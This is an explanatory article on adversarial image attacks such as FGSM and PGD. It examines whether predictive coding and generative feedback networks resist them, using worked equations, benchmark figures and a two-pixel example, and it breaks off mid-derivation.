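# Predictive coding and generative feedback as defences against adversarial images

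## Adversarial images and the idea of correcting them by feedback

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers do this in a single pass, in which each layer of artificial neurons computes its activity from the layer below and the top layer gives the label. Some networks also have generative feedback, connections that run the other way and let a higher layer reconstruct the activity of a lower one, or the image itself. The network compares the reconstruction with the actual activity and adjusts itself to shrink the difference, usually over several rounds, or iterations. Predictive coding, a theory of how the brain perceives, is the best-known scheme of this sort. Several research groups have proposed it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed slightly to make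 a network misclassify them.

A change to an image too faint for a person to notice can switch a classifier's label from "cat" to "truck", with high confidence in both cases. Researchers discovered these adversarial examples more than a decade ago, and the problem is still unsolved.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a network $f$ with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. An attacker looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

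$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The attack succeeds if the network's top label for $x+\delta$ is no longer $y$. Raising the loss is a convenient way to achieve this because the loss varies smoothly, so the attacker can use calculus to increase it.

The constraint under the "max" is the perturbation budget. The $L_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ caps it. The usual cap for small images is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change every value at once, which means 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes.

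Other studies use the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, often with a cap of 0.5. A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 cap. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm and budget are given.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. An image should count as robust only if no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network classifies correctly under all of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore,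 Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower the figure but not raise it.

The same work gives a geometric account of why these images lie so close to ordinary ones. The team started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. They repeated this many times and found that the resulting images spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of a class. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, whatever it shows. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, which is a correlation but fits the account well.

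### Finding the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Then the attacker moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

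This attack would be the best possible under an $L_\infty$ budget if the loss were linear in the pixels, but the loss is nonlinear, so a single long step can overshoot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, treat the two methods as one-step and many-step versions of a single update:

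$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, typically 2/255, and "proj" pulls any value that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge. The search begins from a random perturbation inside the budget. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss; the descent is on its negative.)

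PGD has settings that experimenters can get wrong through carelessness or wishful thinking, so many researchers now report results on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two automated variants of PGD, a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Bartoldson's team found that 40-step PGD needed much less computation than AutoAttack and that models' accuracies were about 1% higher under it.

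### Noise, corruption and the worst case

Robustness to random noise is a much weaker property than robustness to attack, and a network can tolerate a lot of noise yet still fail on every attacked image. For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose the loss is nearly linear around an image, with gradient $g$. The FGSM perturbation raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, because the change to each value increases the loss. Random noise of plus or minus $\varepsilon$ at each value typically changes the loss by only $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, because the individual effects mostly cancel. When the gradient's entries are similar in size, the ratio between the two on a CIFAR-10 image is the square root of 3,072, or about 55.

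Common corruptions, such as blur, fog or heavy compression, do not depend on the network's gradient, and they often change pixels by far more than 8 steps. A network may therefore withstand every perturbation within the budget but fail on foggy images, or handle fog but fail against PGD.

Work on feedback networks often reports results on noise, common image corruptions and adversarial attacks side by side. For instance, in *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) tested their predictive coding networks on Gaussian noise, then on ImageNet-C (a benchmark with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity), and separately on adversarial attacks. Only the adversarial tests bear directly on security.

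### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker computes the perturbation without regard to the defence, for example on the plain classifier without feedback. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target, computes the perturbation on another network and hopes that it also fools the target. A black-box attacker can submit images to the target and observe its outputs but cannot obtain its gradients. An adaptive attacker knows everything about the target, including its weights and how the defence works, and designs the attack to overcome that defence.

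A well-made adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as weaker methods, because the attacker could always use one of those instead. When it does less, something is wrong with the attack. A recent example is in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a classifier built from coupled oscillators that settle over a few steps. Because the classifier's starting state is random, it was tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$ 8/255 was 76.63%, which would be remarkable for a network trained without attacked images. Accuracy was higher under Square Attack, at 81.81%, as expected for an attack that uses less information. But PGD images made on a different network, a ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to 70.59%, lower than the adaptive attack did.

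An attack made without access to the target network was thus more effective than one that used its gradients. This reversal is a warning sign of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients are uninformative, although adversarial examples still exist. Habibi's team rightly concluded that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce the figure further.

### Adversarial training, the defence to beat

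The standard defence is simple to describe. During training, the developer attacks each batch of images and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above, usually approximated with ten PGD steps, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

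RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks results under AutoAttack. An ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at $L_\infty$ 8/255. The network from the 2018 paper that established PGD training has 44.04% robust accuracy. The top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% and required 300 million synthetic images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

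Some reported figures are higher, but they need careful reading. MeanSparse, an add-on to that same network, scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust model. The leaderboard ranks it second because an attack adapted to the add-on cut its accuracy to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% from plain adversarial training of a vision transformer, a different type of network, but the leaderboard does not include it. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) puts a noisy filter in front of the classifier and reports a gain of 0.6% over the previous best without post-processing.

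| Network (CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28%, or 73.10% under an adapted attack |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

A reasonable yardstick is therefore 74% to 75%. The highest achievable score is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about one in ten attacked images no longer fitted its original label. Based on that small study, human accuracy would level off near 90%.

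One drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of 98 defended CIFAR-10 models was on average 12 points lower than that of the best undefended model. The gap was 7.6 points against undefended networks of the same or similar design. The protection is also partly specific to the kind of perturbation used in training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists two large networks of the same architecture. The one trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations has 69.78% robust accuracy against $L_2$ perturbations of size 0.5, and the one trained against $L_2$ perturbations has 84.97%.

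According to their paper, the RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that run an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks frequently break them and testing them properly takes more work. This rule covers many feedback networks, since their iterations are designed to reduce an error. The robustness figures for these networks mostly come from the groups that built them, using attacks those groups chose.

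### Why feedback looked promising

The visual cortex has many connections from higher areas back to lower ones, which standard classifiers lack. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people need this recurrent processing to recognise difficult images, and can be fooled by obscured images without it.

If a perturbation pushes a network's first pass from "cat" towards "truck", feedback should generate what a truck looks like, and the mismatch with the picture should pull the network's activity back towards "cat". If this works, the developer does not need to train on attacked images or guess which norm an attacker will prefer. However, the feedback starts from an interpretation that the attacker has already corrupted, so it may fill in the details of the wrong answer.

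The value of the idea depends partly on what happens as the number of iterations grows. If feedback removes the perturbation, more iterations should help, at least up to a point, but this is not guaranteed. In the oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues, which is related to predictive coding networks but is not one, going from three steps per block to five lowered robust accuracy from 76.63% to 54.05% and also reduced clean accuracy.

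The other question is whether feedback still helps against an attacker who takes it into account. In a first-pass attack, the attacker computes the perturbation using the output of the first feedforward pass, then tries the image on the network after all its iterations. The feedback may then undo a perturbation that was designed without it. But an attacker with the weights can instead use an end-to-end attack, unrolling the iterations and differentiating through all of them.

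## How predictive coding revises its reading of an image

At each iteration, a predictive coding network uses gradient descent to lower its energy, the sum of the squared prediction errors across all layers. Whether this moves the network away from the attacker's label depends on what it can predict and on the direction in which its predictions pass through the layers.

Most such networks derive from a model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. They wanted to explain endstopping rather than stop attacks. In endstopping, some visual neurons respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one. In natural scenes a short bar is usually part of a longer one, so a higher layer that has learned from such scenes predicts that the bar continues. When it does, little error remains, and the neurons that carry the error respond weakly. The review *Predictive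 Coding* (2021) attributes the model's success with endstopping to these top-down predictions.

### Rao and Ballard's model

Let $x$ be the list of an image's pixel values. The model explains $x$ by a shorter list $r$, the activities of a layer of neurons, which Rao and Ballard call the causes of the image. Each neuron has a pattern, such as an edge at a certain place and angle, and the patterns form the columns of a weight matrix $U$. Mixing the patterns in the proportions $r$ gives the prediction $\phi(Ur)$, where $\phi$ either leaves its input alone or squashes large values. A second layer predicts $r$ in the same way. Call its prediction $r^{td}$, for "top-down". The energy is

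$$E=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\|x-\phi(Ur)\|^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_{td}^2}\|r-r^{td}\|^2+\alpha\|r\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error at the pixels, the second is the squared error at the causes, and the third is a penalty on large activities. A similar penalty on large weights is constant after training. The variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_{td}^2$ determine how much each error counts. In their endstopping simulations, Rao and Ballard set these to 1 and 10, so an error at the pixels counted ten times as much as an equal error at the causes.

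*Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) derives a probabilistic meaning for this formula. If every image is a prediction plus random Gaussian noise, and the causes vary around their own prediction in the same way, then $E$ is, up to constants, the negative logarithm of the joint probability of image and causes. The $r$ with the lowest energy is therefore the most probable explanation of the image. Karl Friston later identified the energy with variational free energy, a quantity from approximate Bayesian statistics. Van Zwol and colleagues find that label somewhat misleading, because the network keeps only its single best explanation and not the uncertainty around it. The assumption of Gaussian noise matters more for security, because an attacker's perturbation is not random.

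To lower the energy, $r$ moves against the gradient, $dr/dt=-\tfrac{k}{2}\,\partial E/\partial r$, where $k$ sets the speed. In the first term of $E$, $r$ sits inside $\phi(Ur)$, so the chain rule gives $-\tfrac{2}{\sigma^2}U^\top D\,(x-\phi(Ur))$, with the slopes of $\phi$ on the diagonal of $D$. The second term contributes $\tfrac{2}{\sigma_{td}^2}(r-r^{td})$ and the third $2\alpha r$. Multiplying by $-k/2$ yields the update:

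$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{k}{\sigma^2}\,U^\top D\,\big(x-\phi(Ur)\big)+\frac{k}{\sigma_{td}^2}\,\big(r^{td}-r\big)-k\alpha r$$

The first term fits the causes to the image. Multiplication by $U^\top$ compares the unexplained part of the image with each neuron's pattern. The neuron's activity rises if the unexplained part resembles the pattern and falls if it resembles the pattern's negative. If the unexplained part resembles none of the patterns, the term has no effect.

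The second term pulls the causes towards what the layer above predicts. This brings in context, but also any error an attacker has already caused in the upper layer. The last term shrinks every activity a little, so a neuron stays active only if it helps to explain something.

Rao and Ballard's model sends errors upwards through the same weights that carry predictions downwards. Networks with separate upward weights can still follow the energy's gradient. The network in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) computes it by automatic differentiation, which also amounts to passing the error through the transposed feedback weights. The Predify networks of Choksi and colleagues use a closely related update. Training lowers the same energy by changing the weights, more slowly and over many images. At test time the weights stay fixed and only the activities change.

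### A network with two pixels

Suppose that an image has two pixels and that a single neuron, with activity $r$, has to read it. The neuron's pattern is $w=(1,0)$, so it predicts $(r,0)$: a first pixel that varies and a second that is always 0. Separate upward weights $v=(1,2)$ supply the first reading, $r_0=v\cdot x$. Each iteration then takes a step of size 0.5 down the energy $E=\tfrac12\|x-wr\|^2$:

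$$r_{t+1}=r_t+0.5\,w\cdot(x-w\,r_t)$$

The clean image is $(1,0)$. The first pass gives a reading of 1, which predicts the image exactly, so the iterations change nothing. Any reading below 0.5 counts as an error.

Training would not reveal a problem with the weight of 2 on the second pixel, because that pixel is 0 in ordinary images, so $v$ gives the same reading as the sensible weights $(1,0)$. An attacker can exploit this by lowering both pixels by 0.3, which turns the image into $(0.7,-0.3)$. The first pass then gives a reading of $0.7-0.6=0.1$.

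| Iterations | Reading | Prediction | Remaining error | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.55 | (0.55, 0) | (0.15, −0.3) | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.625 | (0.625, 0) | (0.075, −0.3) | 0.048 |
| Limit | 0.7 | (0.7, 0) | (0, −0.3) | 0.045 |

Two iterations correct the mistake. The energy never reaches zero because no value of $r$ can predict the −0.3 in the second pixel. That part of the perturbation remains unexplained and stops affecting the reading.

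The pattern is easy to write down in general. For an image $(x_1,x_2)$, each iteration halves the distance between the reading and $x_1$, so

$$r_t=x_1+2\cdot0.5^t\,x_2$$

The reading moves by $1$ per unit change in the first pixel and by $2\cdot0.5^t$ per unit change in the second. Feedback gradually removes changes that the generative model cannot produce and fully preserves those it can.

With an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the most damaging perturbation lowers both pixels by $\varepsilon$, and the reading after $t$ iterations is $1-\varepsilon(1+2\cdot0.5^t)$. The network withstands budgets up to about 0.17 with no iterations, 0.25 with one, 0.33 with two and 0.4 with three. With more iterations, the largest budget it can withstand approaches 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0.6$, the reading starts at −0.8 and rises to −0.2, 0.1 and 0.25 over the first three iterations, but it never exceeds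 0.4, so no number of iterations is enough.

Under this budget the attacker can ignore the feedback without weakening the attack, since the same perturbation is the worst at every iteration. Under an $L_2$ budget, the best attack on the first pass differs from the best attack on the settled reading. With a budget of 0.6, a first-pass attack mostly changes the second pixel, to which $v$ is more sensitive, and shifts the image by about $(-0.27,-0.54)$. The first reading is −0.34, but feedback raises it to 0.73. An end-to-end attack on the settled reading lowers only the first pixel, by 0.6. The reading is then 0.4 at the first pass and stays there, because the prediction $(0.4,0)$ matches the attacked image exactly. Testing only the first-pass attack would therefore make the feedback look more effective than it is.

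The number of iterations is hard to interpret without the step size. If each step were 0.01 instead of 0.5, correcting the reading of $(0.7,-0.3)$ would take 110 iterations instead of two. A study that finds no benefit after ten iterations may have stopped too early.

Larger linear networks behave in the same way, with the span of the patterns, the set of all images that some mixture of them can produce, in place of the first pixel. Once the network has settled, the part of a perturbation at right angles to the span has no effect, and the part inside it remains. With 100 patterns and the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, only about 3% of the squared length of random noise falls within the span, so feedback should be good at removing noise, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that lies within the span.

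With nonlinear predictions, the energy may also have several minima, and the first pass determines which one the network reaches. If the neuron in the example predicts $(r^2,0)$ instead of $(r,0)$, readings of 1 and −1 explain the clean image equally well. When the attacker lowers only the second pixel, by 0.6, the first reading is −0.2, and small steps down the energy move it to −1. The linear network would have recovered fully from this perturbation, because its prediction for the second pixel is always 0. The nonlinear network's reading instead moves further from the correct value of 1 with each iteration, even as its prediction error falls.

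### Which way the predictions run

All this depends on a neuron that predicts pixels. But *Making Predictive Coding Networks Generative* (2019) observes that many networks called predictive coding networks send predictions from the image up towards the label, and errors down. Van Zwol and colleagues call these networks discriminative, and call networks whose predictions run towards the image generative. Interest in discriminative networks grew because they offer a more brain-like way to train a classifier than backpropagation, the standard training algorithm.

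The two kinds behave very differently at test time because of clamping, which means holding a layer's activities at given values while the rest of the network adjusts. During training, researchers usually clamp the bottom layer to an image and the top layer to the correct label. The layers between them generally cannot satisfy every prediction at once, so the network has to iterate to find the best compromise. At test time nobody supplies the label, so the top layer is free to adjust.

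Consider a discriminative network with its bottom layer $a^0$ clamped to the image. Layer $\ell$ receives the prediction $\phi(W^{\ell-1}a^{\ell-1})$ from the layer below, and the energy is

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|a^\ell-\phi(W^{\ell-1}a^{\ell-1})\big\|^2$$

A single feedforward pass sets every layer equal to its prediction. Every term in the energy is then zero, and since the energy cannot be negative, this is its minimum. Van Zwol and colleagues reproduce a proof that the network has no other equilibrium. The top layer $a^L$ appears in only one term, so its error must be zero at equilibrium. The layer below then receives no correction from above, so its error must also be zero, and the same argument applies to each layer beneath it.

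Iterating a discriminative network after a feedforward pass therefore changes nothing. In the two-pixel example, reversing the direction of prediction gives the energy $\tfrac12(r-v\cdot x)^2$. The attacked image $(0.7,-0.3)$ produces a reading of 0.1 with zero error, so further iteration leaves the reading unchanged. If a discriminative network does resist attack, its resistance comes from the weights it learned in training, and the attacker can treat it as an ordinary classifier.

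For a generative network, generating an image is easier than classifying one. With its top layer clamped to a label, it produces an image with no prediction errors in one downward pass. To classify, it must work backwards from a clamped image to the causes. It has no ready formula for this, so it must search iteratively, lowering the energy at each step.

In *Bidirectional predictive coding*, Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025) trained discriminative and generative networks with the same layer sizes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The discriminative network classified 98.43% of clean test images correctly, while the generative one classified 83.48% correctly, even with 100 iterations for each image. To find out why, they mapped the energy of small networks on a toy problem with four data points in two classes. The generative network's energy was lowest at the average of each class,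 which suggests that it classifies by comparing an image with a blurry template. The discriminative network had low energy across wide regions, including places far from any data, so a small prediction error does not guarantee that an input is sensible, at least when the predictions run upwards.

### A fast guess and a slow refinement

A generative network also needs an initial guess, and a poor one takes many iterations to correct. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) adds a second set of weights that run upwards and produce this guess quickly. This fits what is known of human vision, which recognises many objects within about 150 milliseconds, too fast for many rounds of feedback.

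Inference has two phases. The upward weights first make a guess at the activities of every layer in a single pass. The network then refines those activities by lowering the generative energy, exactly as in Rao and Ballard's model. In training, the downward weights learn from the errors that remain once the activities have settled, and the upward weights learn to predict the settled activities. The two-pixel network has this form, with $v$ for the guess and $w$ for the refinement.

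Tschantz and colleagues found that the hybrid needed dozens fewer iterations than a purely generative network to classify MNIST images, because it started from a good first guess. They allowed each network a fixed number of iterations. With ten, the generative network failed to classify at all, while the hybrid did about as well as it did with more. With 25, the generative network's accuracy slowly declined as training went on. With 50, it roughly matched the hybrid before slipping late in training, and with 100 the two were equal.

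The team also let the hybrid stop iterating once its average prediction error fell below a threshold. As training progressed, the number of iterations dropped towards zero. It rose sharply when they switched from the lower digits to the higher ones, which the network had not seen. An attacked image might also trigger extra iterations if the perturbation leaves a prediction error. But the image $(0.4,0)$ in the two-pixel example leaves none, so a network with this stopping rule would accept the wrong reading at once.

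The best sign that refinement can correct a bad guess comes from an experiment with only 100 training digits, in which the upward weights alone performed poorly but the full hybrid still did well. However, the bad guesses came from a lack of training, and nobody had chosen them to be hard to correct. Tschantz and colleagues also found that the network's uncertainty about the label fell steadily during refinement in their example, though this is an improvement only if the network is settling on the correct label.

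The hybrid's weakness is its accuracy. Because the guess sets only the starting point, the final answer is about as good as the generative model allows. Oliviers and colleagues measured 86.22% on MNIST, and their remedy was to keep both directions of prediction in the energy throughout:

$$E=\frac{\alpha_{gen}}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\|x_\ell-W_{\ell+1}\phi(x_{\ell+1})\|^2+\frac{\alpha_{disc}}{2}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\|x_\ell-V_{\ell-1}\phi(x_{\ell-1})\|^2$$

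Here $x_1$ is the image, $x_L$ is the label layer, $W$ holds the downward weights and $V$ the upward ones. Each layer now has two errors, one for the prediction from above and one for the prediction from below.

| Network | Predictions that shape the final answer | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Upward | 98.43% | 89.74% |
| Generative | Downward | 83.48% | 77.00% |
| Hybrid | Downward, after an upward first guess | 86.22% | 80.34% |
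| Bidirectional | Both | 98.10% | 89.24% |

Fashion-MNIST is a similar collection of clothing pictures. The gap is even wider on CIFAR-10, with 85.06% for the bidirectional network and 37.20% for the hybrid. In that experiment, both networks also had to learn to reconstruct the images.

The gain in clean accuracy may come with weaker correction. If both errors have equal weight in the two-pixel example, the reading settles at 0.4, halfway between the pixel's value of 0.7 and the first guess of 0.1. This reading is still wrong, whereas the purely generative refinement would have corrected it. The upward prediction keeps pulling the reading back towards the attacker's choice, however many iterations are run.

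Oliviers and colleagues found that good classification required a larger weight on the upward errors than on the downward ones. This is partly because typical energies on test images were about 50 for a generative network and 0.1 for a discriminative one, and the weights must offset this difference. The ratio therefore does not carry over directly to two pixels, but a designer who raises the upward weight to improve accuracy on clean images also gives the vulnerable first guess more influence on the outcome.

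The bidirectional network does cope well with missing pixels. When the team removed random pixels from MNIST images, the network kept high accuracy with up to 80% of them missing, whereas the discriminative network's accuracy fell sharply beyond 50%. The downward predictions filled in the gaps, although the team allowed 600,000 iterations to make sure the activities had settled, compared with 100 for intact images. The test also identified the missing pixels to the network, which left them unclamped. An attacker does not mark the altered pixels, so the network has to treat every pixel as evidence.

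### Changing the activities or changing the picture

In every network described so far, the image stays fixed at test time and only the activities inside the network change. The network therefore keeps comparing its predictions with the input pixels, including the adversarial perturbation.

In some defences, the network also changes the image. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, place a predictive coding network in front of an ordinary classifier. They first clamp the bottom layer to the attacked image and let the network settle. Then they release the bottom layer and run the network again, so that each pixel moves towards the value the layer above predicts for it. The altered image goes to the classifier, which needs no retraining, so this kind of defence is easy to add to an existing system.

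In the two-pixel example, the clamped phase ends with a reading of 0.7 and an error of −0.3 at the second pixel. Once released, that pixel drifts to 0 and the image becomes $(0.7,0)$. An ordinary classifier with the weights $v$ then gives the correct reading of 0.7, but it would have given 0.1 for the attacked image.

Clamping the pixels first gives the activities a chance to recover before the image changes. If the network instead releases the pixels straight after the first pass, when the reading is still 0.1, the reading rises towards the first pixel while the first pixel falls towards the reading. If both move at the same rate, they meet at 0.4, and the network has altered the image towards the attacker's reading. Once released, the image no longer constrains the network to match what was in front of the camera, and any picture that the generative model can produce has zero energy, whatever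 it shows.

Neither revising the reading nor repairing the picture helps with the image $(0.4,0)$, because both rely on prediction error and the network predicts this image perfectly.

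## What theory says about stability and robustness

A predictive coding network can settle reliably on an interpretation of every image and still be easy to fool. The network settles when its activities approach a fixed point while the image stays the same. At that point, further iterations no longer change the activities. Resistance to attack depends on how far the fixed point moves when someone changes the image. The literature calls both properties "stability", so a proof that a network settles can look like a proof that it resists attack.

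In *(Non-)Convergence Results for Predictive Coding Networks*, Frieder and Lukasiewicz (2022) proved that these networks converge for any input if the weights and starting activities are small enough. They also found a small network outside that range that can diverge.

### How far the fixed point moves

At a fixed point $r^*$ the gradient of the energy with respect to the activities is zero. If the image changes by a small amount $dx$, the activities have to shift so that the gradient stays at zero:

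$$\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial r^2}\,dr^*+\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial r\,\partial x}\,dx=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{dr^*}{dx}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial r^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial r\,\partial x}$$

The mixed derivative on the right measures how much a change in the image changes the energy's gradient with respect to the activities. The inverted matrix is the energy's curvature, and higher curvature means the activities move less in response. Where the energy is nearly flat, because several interpretations explain the image almost equally well, a small change in the gradient moves the activities a long way.

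Convergence only requires the energy's curvature to be positive, however small. For example, a neuron with activity $r$ that predicts one pixel $x$ through a weight $s$ has energy $\tfrac12(x-sr)^2$. The curvature in $r$ is $s^2$, and the fixed point is $x/s$, so its sensitivity to the pixel is $1/s$. With $s=0.01$ and a suitable step size, the neuron converges to the same fixed point from any starting activity, but changing the pixel by 8/255 moves that fixed point by about 3.

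A penalty on large activities, like the one in Rao and Ballard's model, does limit the sensitivity. For a linear layer with patterns $U$ and energy $\tfrac12\|x-Ur\|^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|r\|^2$, the formula gives

$$\frac{dr^*}{dx}=(U^\top U+\alpha I)^{-1}U^\top$$

If $U$ stretches some direction by a factor $s$, the sensitivity in that direction is $s/(s^2+\alpha)$, which never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the activities move at most five times as far as the image. The drawback is that the network barely responds to faint patterns, including ones that distinguish two classes.

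The reconstruction $Ur^*$ is less sensitive than the activities. Its sensitivity is $s^2/(s^2+\alpha)$, which is at most 1, so the reconstruction never changes more than the image does. In a linear network, this limit benefits a classifier that uses the reconstruction but may not benefit one that uses the activities directly.

The formula is local, though. When the energy has several minima, a small change to the image can move the activities to a different minimum, which no derivative at the old one can predict. The formula also assumes the network has fully settled. If the iterations stop early, the reading still depends on the first guess, as it did on the second pixel in the two-pixel example. For a discriminative network, whose predictions run from image to label, the formula just gives the derivative of the feedforward pass.

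### The 2024 stability and robustness bounds

Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, study such a discriminative network. They split its energy into the loss at the output, $L$, and the residual energy of the hidden layers, $\tilde E$. Their theorems assume that the activation function and its first few derivatives are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they change at a limited rate. Sigmoid and tanh meet this condition, but ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, does not. Most of the theorems also assume that $L$ and $\tilde E$ are both zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

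By one definition, a system is robust if, under small random disturbances, its state has a high probability of staying close to what it would have been without them. A parallel definition covers random starting states.

| Theorem | Concerns | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Activities | Smooth activation functions limit the prediction errors near equilibrium |
| 3.2 | Activities | The activities converge to an equilibrium with zero energy |
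| 3.3 | Activities | The updates are stable and converge to a fixed point |
| 3.4 | Weights | Training converges faster than backpropagation |
| 3.5 | Weights | Training never raises the energy, so the weights are stable around their optimum |
| 3.6 | Weights | Trained weights recover exponentially fast from a small displacement |
| 3.7 | Weights | Updates approximate quasi-Newton steps, which take the curvature of the loss into account |
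| 3.8 | Weights | This approximation is closer than that of target propagation, another alternative to backpropagation |
| 3.9 | Weights | Training is more stable than target propagation |

None of these theorems covers a worst-case change to a test image. Mali and colleagues write in their conclusion that the networks are robust to perturbed sensory inputs, and in an appendix that stable networks are less vulnerable to adversarial attack. The appendix includes an inequality that would limit how much such a change could affect the output, $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le K\|\delta\|$, but no theorem gives a value for $K$. Their experiments measure training speed and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with plain gradient descent, one version of predictive coding took 62 passes through the training data to reach its best accuracy, compared with 74 for backpropagation.

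Theorem 3.2 comes closest to describing inference on an image, but it can hold for a network that is completely vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The feedforward pass on an attacked image gives the wrong label but is also a zero-energy equilibrium, and the activities converge to it as reliably as they do for a clean image.

Theorem 3.6, which is titled as a robustness result, is weaker than it looks even for weights. Its bound includes a term of the same order as the original displacement, so it would hold even if the weights never recovered. The proof also treats an upper limit on the gradient of $\tilde E$ as if it were the gradient itself. A single weight $W$ with $L=\tilde E=W^4$ meets the theorem's conditions near zero, but if it is displaced, the displacement shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, far more slowly than exponentially.

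Training by predictive coding might still produce more robust weights, for reasons these theorems don't cover. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) argues that predictive coding can reach minima of the same loss that backpropagation minimises, so any advantage would have to come from which minimum it reaches. In a toy experiment, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) added random Gaussian noise to trained weights and found a smaller error in networks trained by predictive coding than in those trained by backpropagation. This has some bearing on adversarial images, because any given change to an image has the same effect as some change to the first layer's weights. But random noise is very unlikely to match the change an attacker would choose.

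### Returning an image to the manifold

The usual argument for generative feedback is geometric. Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, often pictured as a thin curved surface called the image manifold. A classifier learns from examples on this surface, so its behaviour elsewhere is more or less arbitrary. An attacker pushes the image off the surface. Feedback can only generate natural-looking images, so searching for the one closest to the attacked image should lead back to the surface.

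A short calculation gives the conditions under which this works. Let $G(r)$ be the image that the model generates from activities $r$, and suppose that it can generate the clean image $x$ exactly. The attacker adds $\delta$, and feedback finds the generated image closest to $x+\delta$. Because $x$ is itself a candidate, at distance $\|\delta\|$, the image that feedback finds is no further than that from $x+\delta$. By the triangle inequality,

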